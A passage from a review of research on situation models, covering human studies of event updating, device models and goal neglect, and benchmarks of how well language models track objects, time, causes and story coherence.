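Theories also differ on how people revise a situation model. According to event segmentation theory, which Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra (2019) review in *Situation model updating in young and older adults*, people divide experience into events. An event is a stretch of time in one place that an observer thinks of as having a beginning and an end, such as someone brushing their hair. During the event, observers keep a stable model of it and use it to predict what will happen next. When their predictions begin to fail, for example because the person puts down the brush and leaves the house, observers perceive an event boundary, abandon the model and build a new one.

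The event-indexing model instead predicts that readers revise only what has changed. Kurby and Zacks (2012) looked for both piecemeal updates and wholesale replacement by having people type their thoughts after each clause of a story and divide the story into events. People mentioned characters, objects, places and times more often when these had just changed, which suggests small updates. They also mentioned characters, time, causes and goals more at event boundaries, which suggests wholesale replacement. Kurby and Zacks concluded that people make small updates within an event and larger ones at its boundary. *Construction or updating?* (2024) still describes the question as unsettled, and Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra report that much of the evidence for either pattern could be reinterpreted as evidence for the other.

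Objects and places did not show the increase at boundaries, so the evidence for wholesale replacement does not cover facts like the location of the cellar key. Replacement would also be a strange way to handle such facts, because the key stays in the drawer through every later change of scene, and a reader who starts a new model has to carry its location over or retrieve it from memory. People do remember an event less well after crossing a boundary, such as walking through a door into another room. They can also decide afterwards that an apparent boundary was not one. *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?* gives the example of a man who walks into another room, apparently starting a new event, but turns out only to be fetching his coat.

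Ordinary readers don't keep track of every fact as it changes, so a fair comparison with a language model requires people's scores on the same texts. Researchers collected such scores for entity tracking in 2026.

### Learning to operate a device

Following instructions gives people a practical reason to represent the situation. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested how much it helps to know what happens inside a machine. Forty people learned to make one of four lights flash on a small control panel that also had a power switch, a selector knob and two buttons.

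Half of the participants learned only the steps for operating the panel. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise. They also learned that power flows from the ship to an energy booster, then to a main and a secondary accumulator, and then to the phasers from whichever accumulator the knob selects. This group had to pass a quiz on the explanation before learning the procedures. Both groups then had identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

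| Measure | Knew how the device worked | Learned the steps by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures over three later tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where possible | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts are the most revealing measure. Kieras and Bovair deliberately made some of the procedures wasteful. If the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, no accumulator can receive energy, so trying to fire is pointless. People who knew about the booster could work this out, although they had been trained to try anyway.

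This kind of knowledge is a device model, which is general, whereas a situation model represents one occasion. But people could combine the device model with what they saw to work out the situation. For example, they could tell from the lights that the booster had failed this time.

The device model's benefits were limited. Learning it took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training. It helped greatly with some procedures and hardly at all with others. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light showed that it was working, so the fault had to lie in the phasers and trying the other accumulator was useless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, apparently out of habit because it had worked for other malfunctions, even though those with the device model could have inferred that it wouldn't help. A week later, only 11% of those with the device model handled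 this case correctly, against 21% of the rote group. People with the device model were also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button.

### Working out the steps

In a second experiment, ten people were given no procedures and thought aloud as they worked out how to make the light flash. The shortest procedure using the main accumulator takes seven actions, because the knob has to pass through another position. The five people who knew how the device worked all began with that procedure and needed 7.4 actions on average. One of them used nine because he first tried to fire with the power off, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. Four of the other five began with a procedure that takes only five actions, and they needed 26.

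When malfunctions began, the group without the device model averaged 23.1 actions per malfunction on the first run, compared with 9.2 for the other group. In that run, 43% of their button presses made sense given how the device worked, compared with 85% for the other group. They also proposed false rules, such as that the device would not work twice in a row, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. Yet by their last run they needed only 8.2 actions, practically the same number as the group with the device model.

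So people could eventually operate the device competently without knowing how it worked, but knowing saved them a long search. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model helps only when someone has to infer the steps and the model makes this possible. Almost everybody can make a phone call without knowing how the telephone network works. Kieras's later paper, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, reports that explaining a system's overall function and general principles does not help. People need the specific information from which they can infer what to do. The simulation used the amount of inference each step required to predict how long people would pause between actions, and their actual pauses supported the predictions.

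Instructions can also fail because the reader doesn't know which things the words refer to. Glenberg and Robertson (1999), in *Indexical Understanding of Instructions*, taught people how to use a map and compass to identify landmarks. Only some of them could link the words to the actual objects while learning. The two groups did about equally well on a verbal test, but when given new directions, those who had linked words to objects read and followed them faster, looked back at the background information less, and used the compass and map more accurately. Testing people with questions about a text may therefore overestimate how well they can act on it.

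A reader can sometimes follow instructions without representing the situation, by turning each written step into a rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Kieras and Bovair (1986), in *The acquisition of procedures from text*, describe learning from instructions in these terms. People in their experiment learned a series of related procedures for a simple device, and what they learned in one transferred strongly to the next. We would expect this if they reused rules the procedures had in common, and such rules need not include any account of how the device works. Everyday competence involves more than ready-made procedures. In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair found that people who operated devices without choosing to read any instructions only weakly followed standard patterns of action, and even experts seemed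 to be solving a problem as they went.

### Knowing the rule and not acting on it

Someone can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Neurologists first noticed this in patients with frontal lobe damage. Luria described patients who were told to raise a hand when a light came on. They would say "I must raise my hand!" but not raise it. Another patient was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out, he agreed that he wasn't supposed to and kept cutting.

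Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call this goal neglect, which means disregarding a requirement that one has understood and remembered. They found it in healthy people too. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, describe the task. People saw thirteen pairs of letters or digits, one pair every 0.4 seconds, with the two characters in each pair side by side. They had to repeat aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left.

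Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of trials, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could state the rule correctly afterwards. The switch was not too hard for them either, since seven began to obey the sign early in the next block, after the experimenter had asked them to repeat the rule and in some cases questioned them about it after each trial. Five of seven patients with frontal damage ignored the sign. In another group of 41 people in their sixties, everyone who had failed eventually succeeded once the experimenter pointed out their errors.

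Neglect was much more common among people with low scores on a test of solving unfamiliar problems. In the older group, it was almost unrelated to vocabulary (a correlation of 0.05). This is some evidence against the idea that people fail to follow instructions because they don't understand the language. According to Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra, older adults as a group also seem to update situation models about as well as younger adults, although their memory for wording declines. No single experiment compared instruction following and situation-model updating in the same people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

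Duncan and colleagues found that neglect is most likely when a task is new, feedback on errors is weak and there are several requirements at once. A requirement can increase neglect even if it never applies. In a 2008 experiment that Bhandari and Duncan (2014) describe in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, all participants performed the same task with pairs of digits inside coloured shapes. Those who had also learned what to do with digits without shapes neglected the rules for the shapes more often, even though they knew that no digits without shapes would appear.

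Bhandari and Duncan then showed that whether people neglect a rule depends on how the rules are grouped into tasks. Thirty-two people carried out pairs of small tasks, such as choosing a response box under a picture of a vehicle or a book. Adding rules to one task made people neglect other rules of that task, but not the rules of the other task in the pair. Misremembering the rules explained only nine of the 30 cases in which people's accuracy fell to 50% or lower on the infrequent trials that required a special response.

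Duncan and colleagues attribute goal neglect to a weakness in the task model, the representation of rules that a person assembles from the instructions. A situation model instead represents what is the case. Goal neglect therefore shows that people need more than a correct situation model to follow instructions, because a rule also has to control their behaviour at the right moment. It doesn't show that people with a correct situation model fail to use it.

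The review *Following new task instructions* (Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a general separation between knowing what to do and doing it. A person first forms a task model from the instructions, then converts it into a form ready for action. According to Formica's (2020) summary of the evidence, people take the second step only when they expect to carry out the instructions, not when they only have to recognise them later.

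People may also prepare only part of an instruction. Suppose someone is told to press the left key for a certain word, but only in one of two games. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* (Liefooghe and Verbruggen, 2019) found that new instructions prepare the link between the word and the key, but not the link between the word and the game in which the rule applies. *There are limits to the effects of task instructions* (2017) likewise found that new instructions can trigger a response even in a context where people know the rule isn't valid. People seemed to need practice to keep the response to its proper context. These automatic tendencies are small and people can usually overrule them, but they suggest that the conditions and limits of an instruction are harder to put into effect than the action itself.

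### Which instructions depend on the situation

People can do without a situation model when a request spells out the action and they can see everything the action depends on, as with "Press the button under the red light." They rely on one when the request leaves out steps, when something has gone wrong, or when the wording no longer matches the facts, as in Nadia's message. A helper who knows that Omar moved the key goes straight to the drawer, while one who doesn't know can still open the tin, find biscuits and start searching.

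Searching works because trying the wrong tin does no harm and the mistake is obvious. If Nadia had asked Omar to throw away the tin because it was empty, and he had done so before checking, he would have lost the biscuits. People therefore depend most on representing the situation in advance when errors are harmful, hard to reverse or hard to notice.

None of this proves that a machine needs a situation model to follow instructions. Even the people who had no idea how the phasers worked ended up as efficient as those who did, and a machine might learn far more rules than a person could. But the findings do suggest how to test whether a machine has such a model. Success after many attempts with feedback is weak evidence, since trial and error can produce it. Correct first attempts in a new situation, with few actions that make no sense there, are much better evidence that the machine has worked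 out what is true of that situation.

Like people, language models sometimes state a rule and then break it, so a broken instruction does not show that the model misrepresented the situation. Reminders may help tell the two problems apart. In goal neglect, reminding people of the rule often gets them to follow it again, whereas reminding a helper to give the neighbour the key doesn't tell him that it is in the drawer. If reminding a model of the rule is enough to correct it, the model probably had the facts already. If only a reminder of the facts helps, it more likely misrepresented the situation.

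## Testing whether a language model tracks entities

A behavioural test of entity tracking gives a language model a text that establishes where things are, then checks the model's output against that text. Correct answers are the weakest evidence of a situation model, but the stronger kinds depend on them, because researchers can't trace what causes correct answers unless the model gives some. Estimates of how large a model must be to pass range from 410 million parameters (adjustable weights) to 7 or 13 billion with heavy training on program code. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how researchers ask the question and score the answer.

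### Whether a thing exists at all

To track an entity, a language model must first recognize that the text has introduced one. "John owns a dog" introduces a dog that later sentences can refer to, while "John doesn't own a dog" does not. In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 distinguish between the two cases. A model that does should assign a lower probability to "It has a red collar" after "John doesn't own a dog" than after "John owns a dog".

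Comparing the two probabilities directly can mislead, because one context may have some other very likely continuation that lowers the probability of everything else. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a neutral continuation N, "It is not a big deal", which fits both contexts. For each context C they computed the share of the continuation R that refers to the dog:

share(C) = P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

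For almost all items, the share was higher when the dog existed. The models did equally well at distinguishing baking a cake from wanting to bake one, and managing to bake one from failing to. They were at chance in distinguishing "I know that Michael baked a cake" from "I doubt that Michael baked a cake".

A model could pass most of the first experiment by learning only that "it" rarely refers to anything after a negative sentence. Each context in a second experiment therefore contained one thing that exists and one that doesn't, as in "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The model should give "The shirt is blue" a higher probability than "The hat is blue". Each item came in four versions, which swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses.

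People chose the right continuation almost every time. GPT-3 beat chance on every contrast but made many more mistakes, and its score fell sharply when an item counted as correct only if GPT-3 got all four versions right. In 52.3% of the items, the smallest GPT-2 favoured the same noun in all four versions, regardless of which thing Mary had found. GPT-3 did this in 7% of the items. The models made the same errors in text they wrote themselves. About a fifth of GPT-3's continuations of such sentences referred to the thing that did not exist, such as a bag that Chris had failed to knit.

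Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, extended the method to other words that control what a text can go on to mention. "Every farmer worked in the field" introduces no particular farmer, so "He dreamed of the harvest" is an odd next sentence. The researchers tested six models, including four versions of Meta's Llama 3 with up to eight billion parameters. The Llama models got about 75% of these items right, and people got nearly all of them.

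The models did worse when familiar cue words didn't match a sentence's meaning. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that he owned one, so the next sentence can mention the cow. Three of the six models did poorly on this. Adding "in fact" to the next sentence helped most of them, but every model now wrongly gave "In fact, it was just away on the meadow" a higher probability after a sentence saying that the farmer had no cow than after one saying that he had one. Adding it hardly changed people's choices. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which sentences "in fact" usually appears with.

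People don't always follow the theory either. After "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", semantic theory rules out continuing with "He also feeds it", because the sentence introduces no particular donkey. Yet people preferred "He also feeds it" when it followed the conditional rather than a plain statement that John owns a donkey. The models followed the theory. A test based on theory alone would therefore have scored the models above people, even though the models' preferences didn't match people's.

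### The boxes task

The best-known test of whether models track entities through changes is in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). After finding that earlier evidence from probes rested mostly on trivial cases, Kim and Schuster designed the test to block several shortcuts. A model might predict a state that is common in its training data, such as eggs in a bowl. It might rely on a single word, such as "drain", which implies that a beaker is now empty whatever it held before. It might also copy the wording of the examples in its prompt, or fill the slots of a fixed template.

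Kim and Schuster randomly distributed objects, drawn from a set of 100 everyday nouns, among seven numbered boxes. An operation can then put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. No operation empties a box outright, because a model could then ignore everything that came before. Each text describes the boxes, lists up to 12 operations, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains".

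In an invented item of this kind, Box 1 contains the bell and the map, Box 2 the rock, Box 3 the coat and Box 4 the book, and the remaining boxes hold other things. Four operations follow:

1. Move the map from Box 1 to Box 2.
2. Remove the rock from Box 2.
3. Put the key into Box 3.
4. Move the key from Box 3 to Box 1.

| Box | Contents at the start | Operations affecting it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
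| 1 | bell, map | 2 | bell, key |
| 2 | rock | 2 | map |
| 3 | coat | 2 | coat |
| 4 | book | 0 | book |

A model that just repeats the initial description gets Boxes 3 and 4 right, because nothing happened to Box 4 and the key that went into Box 3 came back out. Only the answers for Boxes 1 and 2 show whether the model took the operations into account.

An answer counts as correct if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order. Kim and Schuster compare the model's score with a fairly strong baseline, picking at random from the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. For Box 1, these are the bell, the map and the key.

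Average accuracy over all boxes is a poor measure of entity tracking, because each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that the original seven-billion-parameter Llama got 28.67% of all boxes right. It was right on 97.93% of the boxes that no operation had affected, but only 4.34% of the rest. A version with extra training in arithmetic had a lower average, 27.55%, but did slightly better on the affected boxes, at 5.85%.

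### The first successes came from models trained on code

In Kim and Schuster's first experiment, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat guessing on boxes whose contents had changed. It still got more than a quarter of them right after seven operations on the same box. GPT-3, which was probably about as large, could repeat the initial description but not update it. Two Flan-T5 models also failed to update it, although Google had tuned them on about 1,600 tasks with instructions.

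The prompts contained two solved examples, which might have taught GPT-3.5 both the format and the content of the answer. Kim and Schuster therefore rewrote the examples to share almost no words with the test, using phrases such as placing a furby inside Container A. With these examples, accuracy dropped slightly after more than two operations on a box.

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in two known ways: its training included a lot of program code, and OpenAI had tuned some versions with human feedback. A version trained on code but not tuned with feedback also outperformed the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster suggested that training on code encourages entity tracking because programmers have to keep track of the values of variables.

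They also showed that models pretrained on text can learn the task. After training on examples of the boxes task, T5, a much smaller model, was nearly perfect on new examples in the same format. When the training and test examples shared hardly any words, it was right about half the time on boxes whose contents had changed. A copy of T5 trained from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty, so pretraining on text had helped, though it hadn't produced the ability by itself.

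Kim and colleagues tested whether training on code improves entity tracking by comparing models with versions of the same models trained further on code. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 clearly improved with 500 billion additional tokens of code, and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved with two trillion. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an eight-billion-parameter Gemma gained little. Extra training in mathematics had no consistent benefit. Tuning models to respond to requests helped base models somewhat, but had mixed effects on models already trained on code. The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also tuned to respond to requests, was correct on 64.9% of the boxes with at least one operation.

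None of the model pairs tested extra code against an equal amount of extra prose, so some of the improvement may come from more training of any kind. The mathematics models are only a partial control because several of them had far less additional data. Code clearly helps with this task, but the comparison doesn't show whether a model needs it to track entities.

### Short stories, with people for comparison

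Kim and Schuster didn't test people formally. They expected that nobody could hold seven boxes in memory, although they had no trouble with the task when they could reread the text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on the same short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Anna puts a postcard into a box, then notices a scarf in a basket and moves it to a drawer. In the drawer she finds a watch, which she puts into the box with the postcard. The question is where one of the objects is now.

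The stories have five levels of complexity. At the first level, one object goes into one place, and at the second, it moves once more. The third level has two objects and three places, the fourth has three of each, and the fifth has four of each. Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about so they could separate the story's complexity from how recently the text had mentioned the object.

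Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people and tested them on the first four levels. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to read and answer the question. In half of the main trials they named the place themselves, and in the other half they chose between two options. Excluding anyone who scored below 50% on a task left 41 people for open answers and 43 for forced choice.

Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on open answers, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on forced choice. Each added level cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third. How recently the object had appeared made no reliable difference, so forgetting the earlier sentences does not alone explain why longer stories were harder.

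The first-level scores are odd, though, because people got the answer wrong more than one time in ten. A reader who has just learned that Dora put a book into a basket should not need much of a situation model to say where the book is. Lapses of attention probably account for many of those errors, and for some at the harder levels too. People also presumably answered from memory. A model that beats the scores of these hurried readers might not outperform people who could look back at the text.

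To test the models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared probabilities instead of using the forced choice. Each story continued with someone moving the object from one place to another, and the model passed if it gave a higher probability to the version with the correct starting place. Accuracy in Pythia, a family of openly published base models, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached human level at 410 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models that had first succeeded at the box task. Like people, the Pythia models did worse on more complex stories. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect accuracy at every level of complexity on both kinds of question.

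Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the keys and postcards with invented words such as "pothlard", and with improbable contents such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the original stories, so they weren't just relying on likely places for ordinary things.

Small models did worse on open answers. Pythia, which has had no instruction tuning, scored at or below chance. The tuned versions of OLMo 2, another open family, scored 55.3% with one billion parameters, 65.6% with 13 billion and 93.5% with 32 billion. The first two scores are below the human average of 75.3%, though the models were also tested on the fifth level. Instruction tuning raised scores on open answers by up to 52.4 points but didn't raise them on the comparison of probabilities, where the one-billion model's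 score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that tuning helps a model express what it has tracked without improving the tracking itself.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | Boxes | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is in Box 1? | Where is the watch? |
| Relevant events | Everything that happened to the box | The latest move of the object |
| Correct answer | The exact set of objects | One place, or a higher probability for the right one of two continuations |
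| Result of guessing | Low, since the whole set has to match | 50% when there are two options |
| Size of the situation | Seven boxes, up to 12 operations | Up to four objects and four places |

Drożdż and Heilbron think the main difference is that the boxes task resembles running a program. Numbered containers and repeated commands might favour models trained on code, even if following ordinary narratives doesn't require such training. This is plausible, but they cannot confirm it from their study, because the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 also contained code. They acknowledge that testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without code.

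The type of question may matter as much. In every open-answer story printed in their paper, the correct answer is the last place mentioned together with the object. A model could take the place from the last sentence about the object and ignore the rest of the story. Varying how recently the object appeared doesn't rule this out, because the method works equally well for an object from early in the story. The method is sound, since an object's latest move determines where it is, but it doesn't require a representation of the whole room. By contrast, to say what a box contains, a model has to combine several sentences, some of which add objects while others remove them.

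Swaps provide a better check, because they change positions without naming any. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line who repeatedly changed places in pairs, then asked whether one was to the left or right of another. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, an earlier version of a model that was nearly perfect on the stories. Without written reasoning, it got every question right before any swap, 82% after one swap, and 54% after two, about what guessing would give. Its perfect score before any swap shows that it could follow the description and the question, so the swaps caused the later errors.

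Both types of question matter for following instructions. A helper asked to give the neighbour the cellar key needs to know only where the key is now, but a helper told to "throw away whatever is left in the tin" needs to know everything still in it.

The tests have different chance levels, which exaggerates the contrast between their results. A small model that weakly favours the right place can score well above 50% when choosing between two continuations, but it would rarely produce the exact set of objects. The choice may also be too easy in the simplest stories. In the printed example at the second level, a wallet moves from a bag to a box. The correct continuation mentions the box and the bag, while the wrong one mentions the bag and a basket that the story hasn't mentioned. A model that merely favoured repeated words would choose correctly. The examples at the higher levels avoid this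 problem.

How a model is tested can change its score even when the question stays the same. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the boxes task with different prompts. For boxes with one operation, it got 28.8% right when it only had to complete the sentence, 75.2% with an instruction and over 91% with two solved examples. With seven operations, its scores ranged from 26.4% to 57.3% depending on the prompt. Part of the problem with plain completion is that a sentence ending in "contains the" leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty.

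Comparing probabilities avoids that difficulty but introduces others. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words, includes a version of the boxes task scored by probability. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that models of one type, which learn to fill in blanks, scored about 42% before any training, far above the nominal chance level, because the scoring favours some answers for their length and the frequency of their words. Even after training, the models did best on boxes with five operations and worst on boxes with none, although boxes with more operations are harder to track. Testing an untrained copy of the model first is an easy way to catch such errors.

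Long items cause another problem for small models. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), some items in the boxes task didn't fit into a context window of 128 tokens, so the evaluation cut off the beginning of the text, where the boxes are described. Doubling the window didn't change the ranking of the training texts. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats BabyLM's entity-tracking scores as supplementary because they appear noisier than the other scores.

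The stories therefore give good evidence that a base model with under a billion parameters can distinguish an object's current place from another place in a short text. They don't show that such a model could report the place when asked, or list what a container holds. The early failures with the boxes show that those models couldn't combine several changes into an exact answer in that format, but the models may still have tracked simpler things. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their texts are short and that objects only change place, and never break, melt or turn into something else. They also note that they compared how often people and models made errors but not which errors they made, so people and models with equal scores may have worked out the answers in different ways.

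### Harder items and newer models

Once a model gets a perfect score, testers need items that reveal errors the standard ones miss. In the original boxes task, each object exists only once and every operation can be carried out. A model that treats a removed object as gone from every box therefore loses no points. After studying how their models compute the answer, Tang and colleagues suspected that the models do this, so they wrote three kinds of items in which it leads to errors.

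| Item | Error | Code Llama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction says to remove it from Box 0 | Leaving the hat out of Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | Leaving the pill out of Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | Leaving the peach out of Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

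The larger model rarely failed when an object returned, but it often failed when an instruction didn't match the facts, as in Nadia's message about the tin. Another useful test item would have someone move the container. If Omar carries the desk up to the attic, the key goes with it, although this is never stated. Neither the boxes nor the stories include such a case.

Fewer published tests cover the newest models. Zhu and colleagues could not include GPT-4o because its provider didn't release the probabilities their method requires, and the largest models in Drożdż and Heilbron's study date from 2024. Rezaee and colleagues tested GPT-4o with ordinary questions, and it answered at least 96% correctly after one to ten swaps, without writing out its reasoning. Since newer models are considerably more capable, we would probably learn little about them from the standard box and story tests.

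*EnvSimBench* (2026) evaluates how well more recent models simulate an environment, including the configuration that results from an action. It tested seven models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the right configuration in 99–100% of cases when the action changed nothing, but in only 19–25% when it changed something. This resembles the old Llama's results on untouched and changed boxes, but the cause may be different, because a model can get the new configuration wrong through a mistake about either the previous configuration or the effect of the action.

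## Testing whether a language model follows time, cause and coherence

Following a story requires keeping track of how long events last, how they cause one another and whether they fit what the story has already established, as well as tracking objects and places. Researchers usually test this in language models with stories from experiments on human readers. Instead of reading times, they measure the model's answers, ratings, word completions or the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Models do worse on these tests than on entity tracking, although some of the tests are hard to interpret and most of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

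### Whether Rob has finished the dishes

Human readers keep an event in mind longer if the verb presents it as ongoing ("was washing") than if it presents it as completed ("washed"). Linguists call this distinction aspect. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short stories adapted from research on human readers to test whether language models also respond to it.

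In one story, Rob and Alisha share the housework. One version says that Rob "was washing" the dishes, and the other says that he "washed" them. Alisha waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, there is a sudden loud noise. Rob could have dropped a plate, or Alisha could have knocked over the vase. A dropped plate is less likely if Rob has already finished, so a reader who keeps track of what is still going on should attribute the noise to the dishes more often in the "was washing" version.

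The seven models were two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, plus GPT-4o. Each question came in 30 forms, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts, so that no result depended on a single phrasing.

The first experiment tested whether the model could identify the state an event leads to. After a story in which Lena runs down the stairs, the model had to classify a phrase such as "Lena downstairs" as true, false, both or impossible to decide.

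| Story | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models mostly answered as if Lena had arrived, whichever form the verb took. When they saw the sentence without the story, some did better and others worse, but accuracy on ongoing events stayed low. De Langis and colleagues suspect that frequency is the cause. Stories usually report events with a natural endpoint as completed, so the models may have learned that pattern without learning what the rarer form means.

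The expected answers are debatable, though. "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she reached the bottom, which may be why many people also gave an unexpected answer. The prompt also contained one worked example, in which Nancy painted her wall and the correct answer was that the wall had fresh paint on it. A model that imitated this example would treat every event as completed.

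### What made the noise

When people complete a word fragment such as "A P _ _ _", a word that is active in memory, such as "apple", comes to mind more easily. The second experiment gave the models fragments that fitted a word from the sentence about Rob, either right after that sentence or at the end of the story. The models produced the word 33% less often on average at the end than right after the sentence, and the difference between the two versions of the story shrank. De Langis and colleagues argue that the ongoing event should have stayed in focus if the models maintained a situation model as people do.

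This is weak evidence. A language model can still attend to the word "dishes" at the end of the story, and it may simply favour words it has just processed. In the statistical appendix, the models produced the word more often for completed events (49%) than for ongoing ones (41%), the reverse of the human pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that the models roughly matched people when the fragment came early.

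In the third experiment, people and models answered a direct question about why there was a loud noise. The models blamed the dishes in 35% of answers when Rob was still washing them and in 17% when he had finished. People also blamed the dishes more often when he was still washing them. Most models blamed the dishes less often than people did, but the larger ones came closer to the human rate for ongoing events. When Rob had finished, about a third of people still blamed the dishes, a higher rate than any model's.

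De Langis and colleagues interpret this last difference as a sign that people look for connections more flexibly than the models do. But dishes that Rob has already washed are a poor explanation for the noise. The models lose marks here for respecting what the verb form implies, even though they lost marks in the first experiment for ignoring it. The scoring may also have added to the difference, unless the human study used the same rule. An OpenAI model graded the answers and was told to reject any that treated the event as completed. It might have rejected an answer such as "the clean plates slid off the rack", which would lower the models' score specifically in this condition.

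No model resembled people on every measure. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did well on causes but not on the other two tasks.

*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tests models' judgments of how long events seem to last, using short stories based on five known illusions, such as the way emotion seems to stretch time. It reports that models showed the same biases as people but exaggerated them, choosing the answer that the psychological literature predicts 17 percentage points more often on average. A model trained on descriptions of these illusions could give these answers without representing how time passes in the story.

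### The vegetarian's cheeseburger

People read more slowly when a vegetarian in a story orders a cheeseburger. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 25 pairs of such stories. Eighteen pairs came from experiments on people, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. The two stories in each pair are identical except for one passage, which makes a later sentence fit the story in one version and clash with it in the other.

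One measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. For a sentence of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i given the preceding tokens. The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish the two versions, and asked the models to rate each story.

| Measure | Accuracy in telling the versions apart, across six models |
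|---|---|
| Perplexity of the critical sentence | 69–88% |
| Probe at the end of the critical sentence | 80–96% |
| Probe at the end of the story | 60–82% |
| The model's rating of coherence | 52–77% |
| The model's rating of quality | 41–67% |

On a seven-point scale, the largest Llama rated the coherent stories 6.5 on average and the incoherent ones 4.6. The smallest Qwen rated them almost the same, at 6.63 and 6.61. Asking for a true-or-false judgement instead didn't help. Two small models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, one described it as odd that a man who goes for walks also does other workouts.

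Perplexity and the first probe measure the response to the sentence that creates the contradiction, whereas a model that rates the whole story has to find that sentence itself. The activations might also reflect only that the cheeseburger is surprising. These results therefore don't establish that the models detect the contradiction and fail to report it.

The published version of the study tested this with a third kind of story, in which Joan overhears people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary, so the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything, although the word "vegetarian" still appears. Probes distinguished these stories from the incoherent ones with only 41–64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on learned expectations about stories rather than a situation model.

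Surprise alone doesn't account for the results either. If the activations encoded only surprise, probes should easily distinguish the explained stories from the plain coherent ones, in which Mary never worries about her diet, but the probes' accuracy was only 43–54%. Either the explained stories fall in between, or there were too few stories for the probes to learn the difference. The first possibility would resemble the human result, because such explanations reduce people's difficulty with the cheeseburger without removing it.

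The study also compares contradictions of character, like Mary's, with contradictions of setting, such as a rainstorm on a desert holiday. The probes did better on setting, and perplexity rose by a larger amount. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general knowledge, for instance that deserts are dry, than on facts that hold only in the story. The perplexity results don't support this well. For the largest Llama, perplexity nearly doubled in both cases, from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting and from 6.3 to 11.7 for character. The ratio is the better comparison because it reflects how much less probable each token became. For the largest Qwen, the ratio was higher for character.

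The human results also don't show that people differ from the models here. People took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in the stories about setting and 1,914 milliseconds in those about character. These averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so we can't tell from them which kind of contradiction slowed people down more.

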